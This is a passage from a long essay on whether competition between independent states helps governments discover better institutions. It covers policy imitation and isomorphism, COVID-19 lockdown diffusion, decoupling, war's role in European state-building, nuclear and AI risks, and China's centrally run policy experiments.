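| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

One advantage of copying is that repeated trials make results easier to trust. Suppose that one approach in 20 is good, and that a good approach looks successful in 80% of the countries that try it, while a bad one does so in 20% of them by luck. If 50 countries each try a different approach, two good approaches and nine or ten bad ones will look successful on average, so a government that copies one of these has only about a one in six chance of choosing a good one. If the countries instead try five approaches, with ten countries trying each, a good approach will almost always look successful in at least six countries and a bad one almost never will. Governments could then tell good approaches from bad ones much more reliably, but most of the time all five would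 be bad.

The best plan would be for countries to try many approaches first, and then for other countries to repeat the dozen or so that looked promising. Copying is therefore most useful after the first results are in. When countries copy earlier, fewer are left to try something else.

### Pressure, imitation and shared training

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organizations in the same line of work become so alike. Sociologists call this process institutional isomorphism when it comes from pressure, imitation or shared professional norms, whether or not the shared form works best. They present this as a paradox, since managers who each try sensibly to change their own organization end up making all the organizations more similar.

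The first route is coercion, in which an organization adopts a form because another organization it depends on demands it. A country that wants to join the European Union, for example, has to adopt the Union's existing body of law.

The second is mimetic, meaning that organizations imitate others when they are unsure what to do. In the late nineteenth century, Japan's government sent officials to study the courts and police in France and the navy and postal service in Britain. Both countries seemed to be succeeding, but nobody could tell how much these institutions had contributed to their success.

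The third route is normative and works through the professions. Economists in many finance ministries learned from the same textbooks, meet at the same conferences and sometimes work for the same international lenders, so they will tend to agree on what a competent ministry looks like without anyone forcing them to.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to grow more alike where they depend on the same source of money, where their goals are vague, and where nobody is sure which methods work. The last condition is bad for discovery because governments are most inclined to copy each other when nobody knows what works, which is also when separate trials are most useful.

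### The imaginary island

The same reasoning can apply to whole countries. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) imagine that explorers find an unknown society on an island. The islanders would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a census with standard categories and an economic plan. Anyone could predict most of this without knowing the island's history or customs.

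In this account, states get much of their structure from a worldwide model of what a proper state should be. International organizations, scientists and other professionals maintain the model, and the officials who build a new state are mostly "enactors of scripts". There is no world government to impose the model, and Meyer and colleagues argue that this is why it spreads as it does. More than 130 new states have formed since 1945, and each had to present itself to other states as a recognized kind of state.

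One example is the length of school stages. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wanted comparable figures on enrolment, so they chose to report six years of primary school followed by two secondary stages of three years each. Many countries later adopted this reporting format as the structure of their schools, generally without investigating whether it suited them.

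The rise in women's university enrollment is a weaker example. It was rapid almost everywhere over about the same period, in rich and poor countries and in Western and Islamic ones. Meyer and colleagues argue that only common world forces can explain this. They may be right, but those forces need not have been cultural. Smaller families and more office jobs would also have led more women to attend university in very different countries.

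### Councils for nine scientists

In *International organizations as teachers of norms*, the political scientist Martha Finnemore (1993) tested two explanations for the spread of government bodies that coordinate a country's scientific research. If states create these bodies because they need them, the first to do so should be those with many scientists, large research budgets or serious military threats. If states learn from an international organization that a modern state ought to have one, adoption should instead follow the organization's campaign.

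Measures of need did not match the pattern of adoption. Congo founded a national council for scientific research in 1963, when it reported nine scientists working in research and development. Cameroon followed in 1965 with 80.

The timing fitted UNESCO's activities better. In its early years, UNESCO's science programme mainly served scientists, by opening field offices and supporting their international associations. In 1954 its members changed its executive board from individuals to government representatives. UNESCO then increasingly treated science as something for states to direct, and began helping them set up organisations to do so. It started or completed missions to found science policy bodies in 15 countries, from Algeria to Zambia.

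Lebanon shows how this worked. In 1961 a UNESCO official, Yvan de Hemptinne, proposed an elaborate three-tier council, which his superiors made him simplify. A Lebanese commission drafted its own law that November, and de Hemptinne then wrote a version combining the Lebanese draft with his own. His text guaranteed the council at least 1% of the state's budget. UNESCO's director-general wrote that the project had great value as an example.

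Even where local officials wrote the law themselves, they nearly always cited a UNESCO conference as the reason, and most followed its recommendations. Finnemore acknowledges that she worked in UNESCO's archives in Paris, which could make UNESCO look more important than it was. But that bias would not easily explain the citations in national laws or the case of Congo's nine scientists.

These councils may still have been useful, since a country with nine scientists might reasonably want help getting more. But because dozens of governments started with the same design, nobody could compare it with a different way of supporting research in a poor country.

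### Lockdowns in March 2020

Science councils spread over decades, but the COVID-19 pandemic made governments choose policies within days. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tracked five measures in 36 OECD countries between January 15 and March 30, 2020: nationwide school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement and information campaigns. Four of the five spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, although the countries differed greatly in their hospitals, populations and how far the virus had spread.

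The event-history analysis followed each country from its first reported case. Each time another country in the region adopted a measure, a country's own rate of adopting it rose by about 32%, with a margin of error from 13% to 54%. If a country would otherwise have had a 10% chance of closing its schools on a given day, one more closure in its region would have raised that chance to about 13%, and three more would have raised it to over 20%. Densely populated countries also acted sooner, and countries with more hospital beds acted later. A higher death rate at home did not make a country act faster.

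Sebhatu and colleagues infer that governments followed one another more than they followed their own circumstances, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. Deaths lag infections by weeks, so a government that saw hospitals fill up in Italy and acted before its own people died may have been learning rather than imitating. The study also measured time in each country from its first case, so alarming news that reached every government on the same day could make neighbours' decisions look influential. The main results held when the researchers allowed for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on March 11, but that was one piece of news among many.

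Adopting the same measures probably had a drawback, because they did not suit every country equally well. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, estimated the effects of such measures in 40 countries during the first wave of COVID-19. The measures worked better in some countries, including Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland, than in others, such as Singapore, South Africa and France.

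Uniformity also left fewer policies to compare. Sweden kept its schools open for children under 16, and Anna Eva Hallin and colleagues reported in 2022 that young Swedish pupils' reading scores had not fallen. If Sweden had closed its schools too, parents and ministers elsewhere would have had less to compare their own children's results with.

### Two families of constitutions

In a 2011 study, the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg coded the rights in the constitutions of 188 countries from 1946 to 2006. Over that period, constitutions came to contain more rights, and many of the same ones. By 2006, more than nine in ten protected freedom of religion, freedom of expression and private property.

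But Law and Versteeg found that constitutions fell into two families rather than converging on one model. Libertarian constitutions mostly protect people from the state, for example by limiting detention. Statist constitutions give the state duties, such as providing for people's welfare. Constitutions were becoming more alike within each family while the two families moved apart. This is more variety than Meyer and colleagues would lead us to expect, but far less than 188 separate experiments could produce.

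### Institutions that exist on paper

Countries with similar laws may govern very differently. When an organization adopts a formal structure but works in another way, sociologists call it decoupling. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, where Meyer and Rowan argued that many formal structures reflect what society expects an organization to have and only loosely govern its daily work.

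On the imaginary island, creating an education ministry would be easier than building schools. The islanders would adopt an advanced constitution and fail to live up to it. Meyer and colleagues predict that the islanders would become cynical, but that their cynicism would mainly lead to more planning. There is good evidence of such gaps between official commitments and practice in real countries. In 2015, Adam Chilton and Versteeg reported finding no sign that constitutional bans on torture had reduced torture.

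Because of decoupling, countries differ more in practice than their constitutions suggest, but other governments can't easily learn from these differences. Suppose a teaching reform raises literacy by 10 percentage points wherever schools carry it out, but half the countries that officially adopt it never put it into practice. The adopting countries will average only 5 points higher than the rest, so a minister who compares the two groups will think the reform is half as effective as it is. The real differences are in practices that nobody has written down, and governments may deliberately hide them in the official record.

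Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, describe deliberate imitation, which they call isomorphic mimicry. A harmless snake may survive because it looks like a venomous one, and a government agency that achieves little can survive by looking like one that works, with the same organization chart, mission statement and kind of law behind it. A foreign donor can check in a week that a country has an anti-corruption commission, but may need years to find out whether corruption has fallen. The government gets its money and the donor can report a reform, so neither has much reason to investigate further.

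Pritchett and colleagues add a second problem, "premature load bearing". A donor or government gives a new agency more than it can handle, the agency fails, and people lose faith in the reform before local officials have had time to learn how to make it work. They estimate that countries such as Haiti and Liberia would need decades to reach India's level of administrative capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. A forecast that long shouldn't be taken literally, but it does suggest that these countries have gained very little capability from decades of copying the outward forms of successful states.

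Mimicry does more damage than ordinary copying because it hides a design's failure. When Liberia's agency looks like Denmark's but works badly, observers are likely to blame a lack of money or training and prescribe more of the same design. If the agency looked different, they might blame the design itself.

### When likeness is a good sign

Successful experiments should lead to some convergence. Countries around the world vaccinated against smallpox because it worked, and there was no good reason to leave some countries unvaccinated for comparison. Once the evidence for a rule is strong, continued variety mostly means that some people still live under a worse one.

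Michael Keen and Ben Lockwood found in 2010 that countries were more likely to adopt a value-added tax if they were in a programme with the International Monetary Fund, which suggests that pressure or professional advice helped spread the tax, as well as learning. Most countries that adopted it seem to have gained a more effective way of raising money, though this was less clear in sub-Saharan Africa. Governments can copy a good institution for a poor reason, but the same pressure might have spread a bad tax as quickly. It might also have made it harder for a country with an idea for a better tax to get a loan.

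More recently, some states have turned against the liberal parts of the world model, including the idea that independent citizens' groups should be free to organize and accept foreign funding. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted such funding between 1993 and 2012. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO.

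This revolt may not add much variety either, because the countries in it are copying one another. Russia passed a law in 2012 requiring some groups with foreign money to register as "foreign agents", and Georgia and Kyrgyzstan passed similar laws in 2024. Meyer and colleagues had predicted something like this, arguing that nationalist and religious movements that reject the world model still want mass schooling, modern health care and a strong state. They went too far in saying that such movements generally make countries more alike, since the two sides of the divide treat journalists very differently. But a second template only increases the number of approaches from one to two, which in the example of the prisons raises the chance of success from 5% to about 10%.

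### Leaders who don't want to stand out

Robin Hanson worries that a world government would decay, and he thinks something like one already limits what countries try. On Overcoming Bias, he lists fields in which national policies have converged without any formal authority, including pandemics, medicine, finance, schools, nuclear power and aviation. He suggests that policy-makers now belong to an integrated global elite and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus.

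Comparison between governments can expose a bad ruler, but it could also produce this reluctance. Suppose the standard response to a crisis fails 40% of the time, and fails everywhere at once when it does. An untried alternative fails 30% of the time, independently of the standard response. A leader who follows the others will never look worse than they do. A leader who tries the alternative has an 18% chance of failing while the neighbours succeed, and a 28% chance of succeeding while they fail. To avoid that first risk, she may choose the standard response even though it fails more often, much like a governor who avoids experiments because he already expects to be re-elected.

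This may explain why Sebhatu and colleagues found that more democratic countries were slower to impose restrictions in 2020 but more sensitive to what their neighbours did. It also suggests that pressure to conform can come from ordinary voters, rather than an elite, when they compare their government with a neighbouring country's.

Hanson calls his explanation plausible but doesn't measure it. His list also includes some rules that countries benefit directly from sharing and others that they don't. Planes from one country have to land in another, so common aviation rules help, but a country could teach reading in an unusual way without inconveniencing anyone abroad. Medicine offers the clearest support for his explanation. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys. Only Iran has a legal market, so there is only one national trial of whether payment can end the shortage, and other countries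 don't feel obliged to learn from it because Iran is so unusual.

In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson adds that failing cultures now disappear less often. A few centuries ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures living close to starvation, and disease or invasion destroyed many of those with harmful customs. Now there are a few large, rich cultures, which seldom collapse. His number is a guess, and few people would want disease and invasion to play that role again, but he is right that states rarely disappear. Meyer and colleagues cite research by David Strang showing that sovereign countries almost never lose their sovereignty, because other states continue to recognize them. This recognition protects small countries from their neighbours, but it also allows institutions that don't work to survive.

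### How many experiments are there?

Nobody has counted how many distinct approaches the world's governments are trying, and the number must vary by subject. Rich countries alone pay for health care in several quite different ways. Constitutional rights fall into two broad families. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, while Iran allows it. These numbers are all far below 193, the number of UN member states. Imitation probably keeps the number lowest for new problems, where governments would learn the most from experiments.

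The current system of separate countries therefore falls far short of the experiment its defenders describe. Countries choose policies without considering what others need to learn, often copy one another's policies before the results are known, and report what they have adopted more reliably than what they do in practice. Putting them all under one authority would end fewer separate trials than there are countries.

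Independent countries may conform so much that they try only five versions of a policy, but any one of them can start a sixth, even if all the others think it is a mistake. Sweden, for example, did not need anyone's permission to keep its schools open. A count of current policies does not measure this freedom, which countries would lose if they lost their independence.

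## War as a cost of competition between states

An independent country can try a policy that its neighbours think is a mistake, but it can also raise an army and invade them. Even so, many historians believe that Europe grew rich before China partly because it was divided into rival states that often fought one another, while China usually had a single emperor.

David Hume made an early version of this argument in 1742. He thought nothing encouraged learning more than a group of neighbouring, independent states connected by trade and politics. In China, he argued, the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread easily across one vast empire, and nobody had the courage to resist it. Eric Jones revived the argument in *The European Miracle* (1981). Walter Scheidel went further in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that Europe could develop a modern economy only because no later empire replaced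 Rome's.

Europe was more politically divided than China. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) reports that Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300, while a single authority ruled the land from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between 0 and 1800. But Europe and China also differed in religion, family life and access to American colonies, so comparing the two can't show that division caused their different outcomes. The argument also combines several mechanisms, only some of which involve war.

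### War and the growth of states

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his theory in 1975 as "War made the state, and the state made war." A ruler who wanted to keep his throne needed cannon and fortresses, taxes to pay for them, and officials to collect the taxes. His subjects resisted, and Tilly argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that their resistance forced rulers to accept limits on their own power. For example, Charles I of England governed for 11 years without Parliament, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots.

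War did not reliably give parliaments more power. Prussia and Russia fought often, but their parliaments gained little. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, note that central tax revenue rose in some European states but stagnated or fell in others. By 1780, governments collected the equivalent of 172 grams of silver per person in England, 59 in Spain and 9 in China.

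Tilly also claimed that war made states larger, because the winners absorbed the losers and used the losers' resources to fight again. Scott Abramson challenged this in 2017 after mapping European states from 1100 to 1790. He found that the typical state had become smaller and that large states were more likely to disappear than small ones.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, combined Abramson's maps with a list of 346 wars between states. Their measure of territorial concentration, the chance that two random points on the map of Europe belonged to the same state, rose from 9% in 1490 to 23% in 1790. Larger states gained much more territory from their opponents in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had already conquered a lot tended to conquer more. Large states disappeared more often in peacetime, when royal marriages could merge them, but in wartime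 small states were the ones at risk.

This is good evidence that war enlarged the states that survived, though war probably doesn't explain all their growth. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war over the period. The pattern has also reversed since the First World War, as empires broke up and conquest became less acceptable.

However, a larger state isn't necessarily a better one. War tests whether a government can win battles, and it can end other institutional experiments early. Poland adopted a new constitution in May 1791 that strengthened its central government and extended political rights to townspeople. Russia invaded a year later, before anyone could find out how well the constitution would work, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

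### Hoffman's tournament

The Chinese invented guns, but by the 1700s Europeans made and used them best. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) that competition alone can't explain this, because rulers elsewhere competed too. He models war as a tournament in which rulers improve their weapons by using them.

Suppose two rulers want a province worth 100 to each. Each first decides whether to pay 10 to set up an army and a tax system. If only one does, he takes the province without a fight. If both do, each chooses how much force to raise, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total force. Raising force is cheaper for some rulers than for others, for instance because their subjects resist taxes less.

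| Cost per unit of force | Do both compete? | Total force raised | Expected gain of each ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Yes | 50 | 15 and 15 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | 100 | 15 and 15 |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 33 | 34 and 1 |
| 1 and 3 | No | 0 | 90 and 0 |

In the second case, both rulers can raise force cheaply, so for the same money they raise twice as much as in the first case. In the last case, the weaker ruler would lose on average if he competed, so he stays out and the stronger one has nobody to fight.

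More military effort leads to better weapons, because every gun fired and ship launched gives someone a chance to find a better design. Rulers then copy the best methods before the next war. A weapon therefore improves fastest when the rulers using it are evenly matched, want the prize badly, can raise money cheaply and can easily copy their rivals. China's emperors usually had no equal nearby, and their main enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use. EH.Net's review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, adds that China taxed lightly and that its focus on nomads left less money for its navy.

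The model explains why Europeans became better at fighting. It explains less convincingly why they became rich, although Hoffman counts colonialism, the slave trade and even the Industrial Revolution among the consequences. Military competition did have some civilian benefits. John Wilkinson developed a machine for boring cannon in 1774, and a similar method soon produced accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. But in the first row of the table, the two rulers together spend 70 to decide who gets a prize worth 100, and the model leaves out the soldiers and villagers who die.

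### Refuge for thinkers

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasizes that European thinkers could leave a hostile ruler for a friendlier one, or publish abroad. This mechanism does not require war. The Inquisition confined Galileo to his house near Florence, but a printer in the Dutch city of Leiden published his last major book in 1638. Mokyr argues that this worked because Europe was politically divided but culturally connected. Scholars in many countries read Latin and wrote to one another, so someone with a new idea could find readers across the continent.

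Refuge was not always safe. Giordano Bruno, a philosopher and former friar, spent years moving between Geneva, Paris, London and several German cities. He then went to Venice, which handed him over to Rome, where the authorities burned him in 1600. But he had already published many of his books in London and Paris. A single authority over Europe would have had a much better chance of stopping him from publishing at all.

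### The end of the Ming voyages

A divided continent may also be safer from one ruler's mistakes. The standard example is the Chinese court's decision to stop the voyages of the admiral Zheng He, who had led seven between 1405 and 1433. His fleets carried as many as 27,000 men and reached East Africa. Jared Diamond contrasts this with Christopher Columbus, who failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage but eventually persuaded the rulers of Spain. Ko and colleagues quote Diamond as saying that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

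Ending the voyages may not have been a mistake. They were expensive, and their main purpose was to display the emperor's power and collect tribute. China also had a more urgent problem on its northern border, where Mongols captured the emperor in 1449. Chinese merchants kept trading overseas after Zheng He's voyages ended, often illegally, and the court legalized much of this trade in 1567. Hoffman doesn't rely on China's turn inward to explain why Europe pulled ahead.

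The ban on private trade supports Diamond's argument better than the end of the voyages does. It applied along the whole coast and lasted, with varying enforcement, for most of two centuries. Merchants who thought it foolish could not ask another Chinese government for permission. But many broke the law, which limited the harm.

### Why Europe stayed divided

Ko and colleagues attribute the difference between China and Europe to the directions from which enemies came. In their model, an army gets weaker the further it is from its capital. If the only serious threat comes from the north, one state can put its capital there and protect everything to the south. If enemies attack from several sides, one capital will be too far from some frontiers, and several states can defend the region better.

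China's main outside threat came from the steppe to the north. Beijing and Chang'an, both near the northern frontier, were the capital for 84% of the years when China was united. China faced an average of 2.5 nomadic attacks per decade, and each additional attack per decade was associated with a long-run rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the probability that China was united. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Arabs from the south. Ko and colleagues could not run the same test for Europe because they had only one count of European states per century. They also concede that outside threats can't explain why Europe kept dividing after 1100, when those threats had faded.

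Geography may also explain why Europe was divided and China united. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) simulates how states formed on a detailed map of Eurasia. Mountains and other obstacles were enough on their own to produce this pattern, and so was the location of good farmland, because northern China has a large, productive core from which one state can dominate the rest. Both explanations imply that Europeans did not choose division because it worked. They also make it harder to credit division with Europe's growth, since the same mountains and farmland may have affected trade and incomes directly.

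Unity also had advantages. In 1750, taxes per person in Europe were about 27% of the cost of bare subsistence, compared with 6% in China, partly because European states had to defend themselves from one another. Ko and colleagues argue that China's population therefore grew faster in peacetime but fell further when the empire failed. It dropped by about a third during the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century, and perhaps by another quarter when the Mongol dynasty fell. After Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse, the Black Death.

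Some of China's apparent population collapses partly reflect failures of record-keeping. Official figures show the population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty ended, but a modern estimate puts the later figure at 23 million. Even so, the contrast with Europe supports the idea that political division is a form of insurance. It also shows that putting everyone under one government doesn't end war. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe.

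### Higher incomes because people died

*The Three Horsemen of Riches* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2013) offers a grimmer reason why war may have made Europeans richer. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population around 1350. The survivors had more land each, so wages rose. Normally, better-fed people would have had more surviving children until wages fell back to their old level, as happened in China after its own epidemics.

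In Europe, higher wages raised the death rate. People spent their extra income on manufactured goods, which drew workers into filthy cities. They also traded more, which spread disease. Rulers could tax the extra income to pay for wars, and marching armies carried epidemics. A French force of 6,000 men spread a plague in northern Italy that may have killed a million people. The higher death rate kept the population small enough for wages to remain high.

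Voigtländer and Voth built a model of this process and chose its parameters to match historical data. At its worst, in the seventeenth century, war added 0.75 percentage points to a normal yearly death rate of about 3%. Trade added 0.25 points and city life 0.15. In the model, the three together raised the share of Europeans living in cities from about 2% to 8%, and war accounted for about 4 of the 6 points. Income per person rose by about 25%, close to the 30% that the historian Angus Maddison estimated for 1500 to 1700.

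The model shows that the mechanism could have been large enough to matter, but not that it was the actual cause. If it was, the case for competition between governments is weaker, because incomes rose without anyone discovering a better institution. On its own, the process reduced Europe's total income, since there were fewer people to earn it. It would not work today because, as Voigtländer and Voth point out, modern incomes depend much more on people's skills than on land per person.

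### The death toll

Europe's great powers were at war with one another in about nine years out of every ten between 1500 and 1800. The table gives estimated deaths in some of the worst European wars. The first two estimates come from Voigtländer and Voth, and the others are commonly cited ranges. All are uncertain and include many deaths from hunger and disease.

| War | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
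| French civil wars, late 1500s | 20% of France's population |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | 5–6 million of the Holy Roman Empire's 15 million people |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1803–15 | 3.5–6 million |
| First World War | 15–20 million |
| Second World War | 60–80 million worldwide |

Not all of these deaths count against having separate states, since the French civil wars were fought mainly between subjects of the same king. China's Taiping Rebellion, also a civil war, killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, more than many estimates of deaths in the First World War.

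Wars between states have recently become more common. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. They included conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel. Russia's war with Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, about 62% of all battle deaths worldwide.

But 57 of the 65 conflicts involving a government in 2025 were not between states. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people that year, including 76,500 civilians killed in deliberate attacks. The civilian toll was so high mainly because of massacres in the city of El Fasher during Sudan's civil war. A world government that kept the peace between its provinces would have prevented the war in Ukraine, but it could still face civil wars like Sudan's, and might cause more of them if it tried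 to hold unwilling provinces by force.

### Division and war without growth

Political division alone was not enough to produce Europe's later growth, though it may have been necessary. Europe was divided and often at war for centuries after Rome fell, yet China was still more technologically advanced in 1300.

Italy had many rival states, famous universities and some of the richest cities in Europe. Foreign armies fought over it for much of the early sixteenth century. According to Maddison's estimates, it was the only European country whose income per person did not rise between 1500 and 1700. India broke into warring states as the Mughal Empire declined in the eighteenth century. Some of these states had excellent artillery, but none industrialized, and a British trading company conquered many of them. Hoffman's model can explain India's weakness in war if its rulers found it harder to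 raise money than European rulers did, but in that case the ability to tax mattered as well as rivalry.

Research by Mark Dincecco and colleagues links past warfare in Africa to states that collect taxes effectively but also have a lot of internal conflict. Tilly's theory predicts the effective taxation, but it also predicts that strong states will provide peace and order. Supporters of the European argument can explain each of these cases by adding another condition, such as low taxes or trade across the Atlantic. Each added condition makes the argument more plausible, but it also means that political division explains less of Europe's success.

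### Did the benefits require war?

Large armies and better guns depended on war or the fear of it, but the chance to find refuge or support in another state did not. Galileo needed a Dutch printer beyond the reach of the Inquisition to publish his book, and Columbus needed a second court to approach. War often made such moves harder by closing borders and making foreigners suspect.

Governments can also build effective states by copying rather than fighting. Cederman and colleagues cite Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang, who found that emulation and learning did more than war to create states in East Asia in the first millennium. Korea and Japan, for example, borrowed heavily from Chinese government and law. Western European countries have not fought one another since 1945, but they have continued to trade, admit one another's citizens and compare policies.

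The best case for war is that defeat is hard to ignore. Napoleon crushed Prussia's army in 1806, and the following year Prussia's government began to abolish serfdom, which reformers had failed to achieve in peacetime. Japan modernized its government after American warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far behind its defences were. Without such threats, a bad government may survive for generations, as North Korea's has. But defeat doesn't reliably lead to reform. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* defends Tilly's theory but argues that rebuilding a state after it loses a war has usually been difficult.

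European history can't show how much peaceful competition would have achieved, because the great powers were rarely at peace for long before 1815. War probably sped up some reforms, especially of taxes and armies. But the benefits most relevant to discovering better institutions, such as having somewhere to take refuge, other governments to copy and a second place to try an idea, required only separate governments and borders that people and ideas could cross. A federation can keep those benefits while preventing its members from fighting one another.

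### Nuclear weapons and AI

Even if war did help Europe discover better institutions, it could not safely do so now. Past wars killed millions of people but left other states able to recover, learn from the disaster and take in refugees, whereas a large nuclear war might leave none able to do so. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests worldwide, and that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. The figure depends on disputed assumptions about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. But if it is even roughly right, having nearly 200 countries would offer little protection, because the same disaster would hit all of them.

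A small yearly risk also adds up over the time that institutional competition takes. Suppose that rivalry between nuclear powers carries a 0.1% chance of such a war each year. Over 300 years, about as long as the period Cederman and colleagues studied, the chance of at least one is 26%. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, that chance rises to 78%. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, but the competing states would have to discover extraordinarily good institutions to justify either chance of war.

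Nuclear weapons may also have prevented wars, since nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with one another. But the weapons protect bad governments as well as good ones. North Korea's rulers have less reason to fear invasion now that they have the bomb, and so less reason to reform. Competition between nuclear powers therefore still carries the danger of war, but it puts much less pressure on governments to improve than war once did.

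Weapons developed with AI could make these problems worse. If AI made it easier to design a dangerous virus, a small country or group could cause a worldwide disaster. A sudden lead in military AI could also end the competition between states. Cederman and colleagues note that new weapons have upset balances of power before. In Hoffman's tournament, a ruler gives up once his cost of raising force is a little more than twice his rival's. If AI gave one country that kind of advantage over all the others, it could dominate them without a major battle, and the competition would have led to a single ruler.

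Autonomous weapons could also undo the most valuable effect of war in Tilly's account, the limits it led kings to accept. Kings accepted parliaments and other constraints because they needed their subjects' money and military service. A ruler whose machines did the fighting, and much of the work that paid for it, would need far less from the population. War could still make such states stronger, but their people would have less bargaining power.

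## What happens when a central government runs the experiments

A single government can keep the peace between its provinces and still let them try different policies. China has done this on a larger scale than any other country, and it offers the most evidence about what a central government can learn by experimenting on its own territory. Its ruling party controls the careers of officials at every level, and its ministries have tested hundreds of policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally.

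Chinese officials call the method going "from point to surface". A ministry announces a trial and usually picks a few provinces, which then choose the cities or counties to take part. If the first sites do well, the ministry adds more, names some as models, and may finally make the policy national. Failed experiments mostly stop spreading, and the government rarely cancels one openly. The Communist Party worked this way during land reform in the 1940s, when it was too weak to change every region at once. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made it a regular part of economic policy in the 1980s and 1990s.

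The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this system "experimentation under hierarchy". *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (Heilmann 2008) found that it worked well where powerful people could profit from new kinds of business. It largely failed to provide social goods such as rural health care, which Heilmann thought would also need active citizens and strict enforcement from the centre. Trials were also politically useful, because people who would have fought a national law could put up with a trial in a few places. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) describes how successive trials changed China's state-owned companies despite strong opposition.

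### Organizing by region or by industry

How easily a central government can run small trials depends on how it divides work among the bodies below it. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) compares two arrangements. In a regional hierarchy, each province runs its own farms, warehouses and transport. In a functional hierarchy, one national ministry runs the farms, another the warehouses and another the transport.

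Suppose a country has 20 provinces, and a farm reform has a 20% chance of working. Each province that adopts it gains 100 if it works and loses 30 if it fails. Introducing it everywhere at once has an expected loss of 4 per province, or 80 in total. If one province goes first, its expected loss is 4, and there is a 20% chance that the other 19 can then adopt a reform they know works. Even if the delay reduces each one's gain by 10, starting with one province has a total expected gain of 338.

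A functional hierarchy can't do this without extra coordination. If the farm ministry changes its methods first, the centre has to fit them to the other ministries' old methods, then do so again when those ministries change too. In the model, such a partial trial is always worse than introducing the change everywhere, so a functional hierarchy would not try this reform. The centre also depends on the ministries for information. A Soviet farm that wanted to switch from grain to vegetables had to deal with nine ministries. If each ministry's report independently had a 90% chance of being accurate, there would be only a 39% chance that all nine were accurate.

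Small trials matter less when success is likely. If the reform had an 80% chance of working, introducing it everywhere would gain 1,480, compared with 1,442 for starting in one province. A functional hierarchy then does better, because the centre works out how the parts fit together once, instead of each province doing it separately. Qian and colleagues point to steel, where the technology was well understood. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967. China started from a similar level in 1969 and reached only 61.6 million by 1989.

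The Soviet government announced long leases for farmers across the whole country in 1989, whereas China's farm reform began in a few counties of Anhui and Sichuan in the late 1970s. The share of Chinese rural households farming on their own account rose from about 14% in 1980 to 80% in 1982 and more than 98% in 1984. This fits the model, but the Soviet Union had also had collective farms for nearly 60 years, compared with about 20 years in China, so far fewer people in the Soviet Union remembered how to run a family farm.

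A functional hierarchy could also tell all its ministries to change their methods in one province. Qian and colleagues reply that top officials would be too busy to run the old and new systems side by side, a limit that AI systems might remove. Either way, small trials don't require independent provinces. But the model assumes that everyone in the hierarchy wants the same thing, whereas Chinese officials also want promotion.

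### Trials in rich places

In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. About 46% of the experiments never led to a national policy, so they were not just a formality before a national rollout.

The commission that coordinates many of these trials says that the sites should be fairly representative of the country. But in 80.7% of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part, compared with about half if sites were chosen at random. Simple trials favoured rich places slightly more than complicated ones did, so the bias probably does not arise because complicated trials need capable local officials. The bias was also worse for policies whose future was uncertain, where the centre most needed a fair test.

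Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. Officials who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one had no such advantage. Cities whose leaders were more likely to be promoted joined more trials. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry's trials there rose by 29%. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest, although a policy that works only where people are content may be a poor choice for the whole country.

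Local officials then spent more to help their trials succeed. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant field, such as farming or infrastructure, by about 5%. Counties that had not been test sites did not raise their spending in this way when a policy became national. The ministries had therefore seen the results of the policy combined with the extra spending.

### Luck with land revenue

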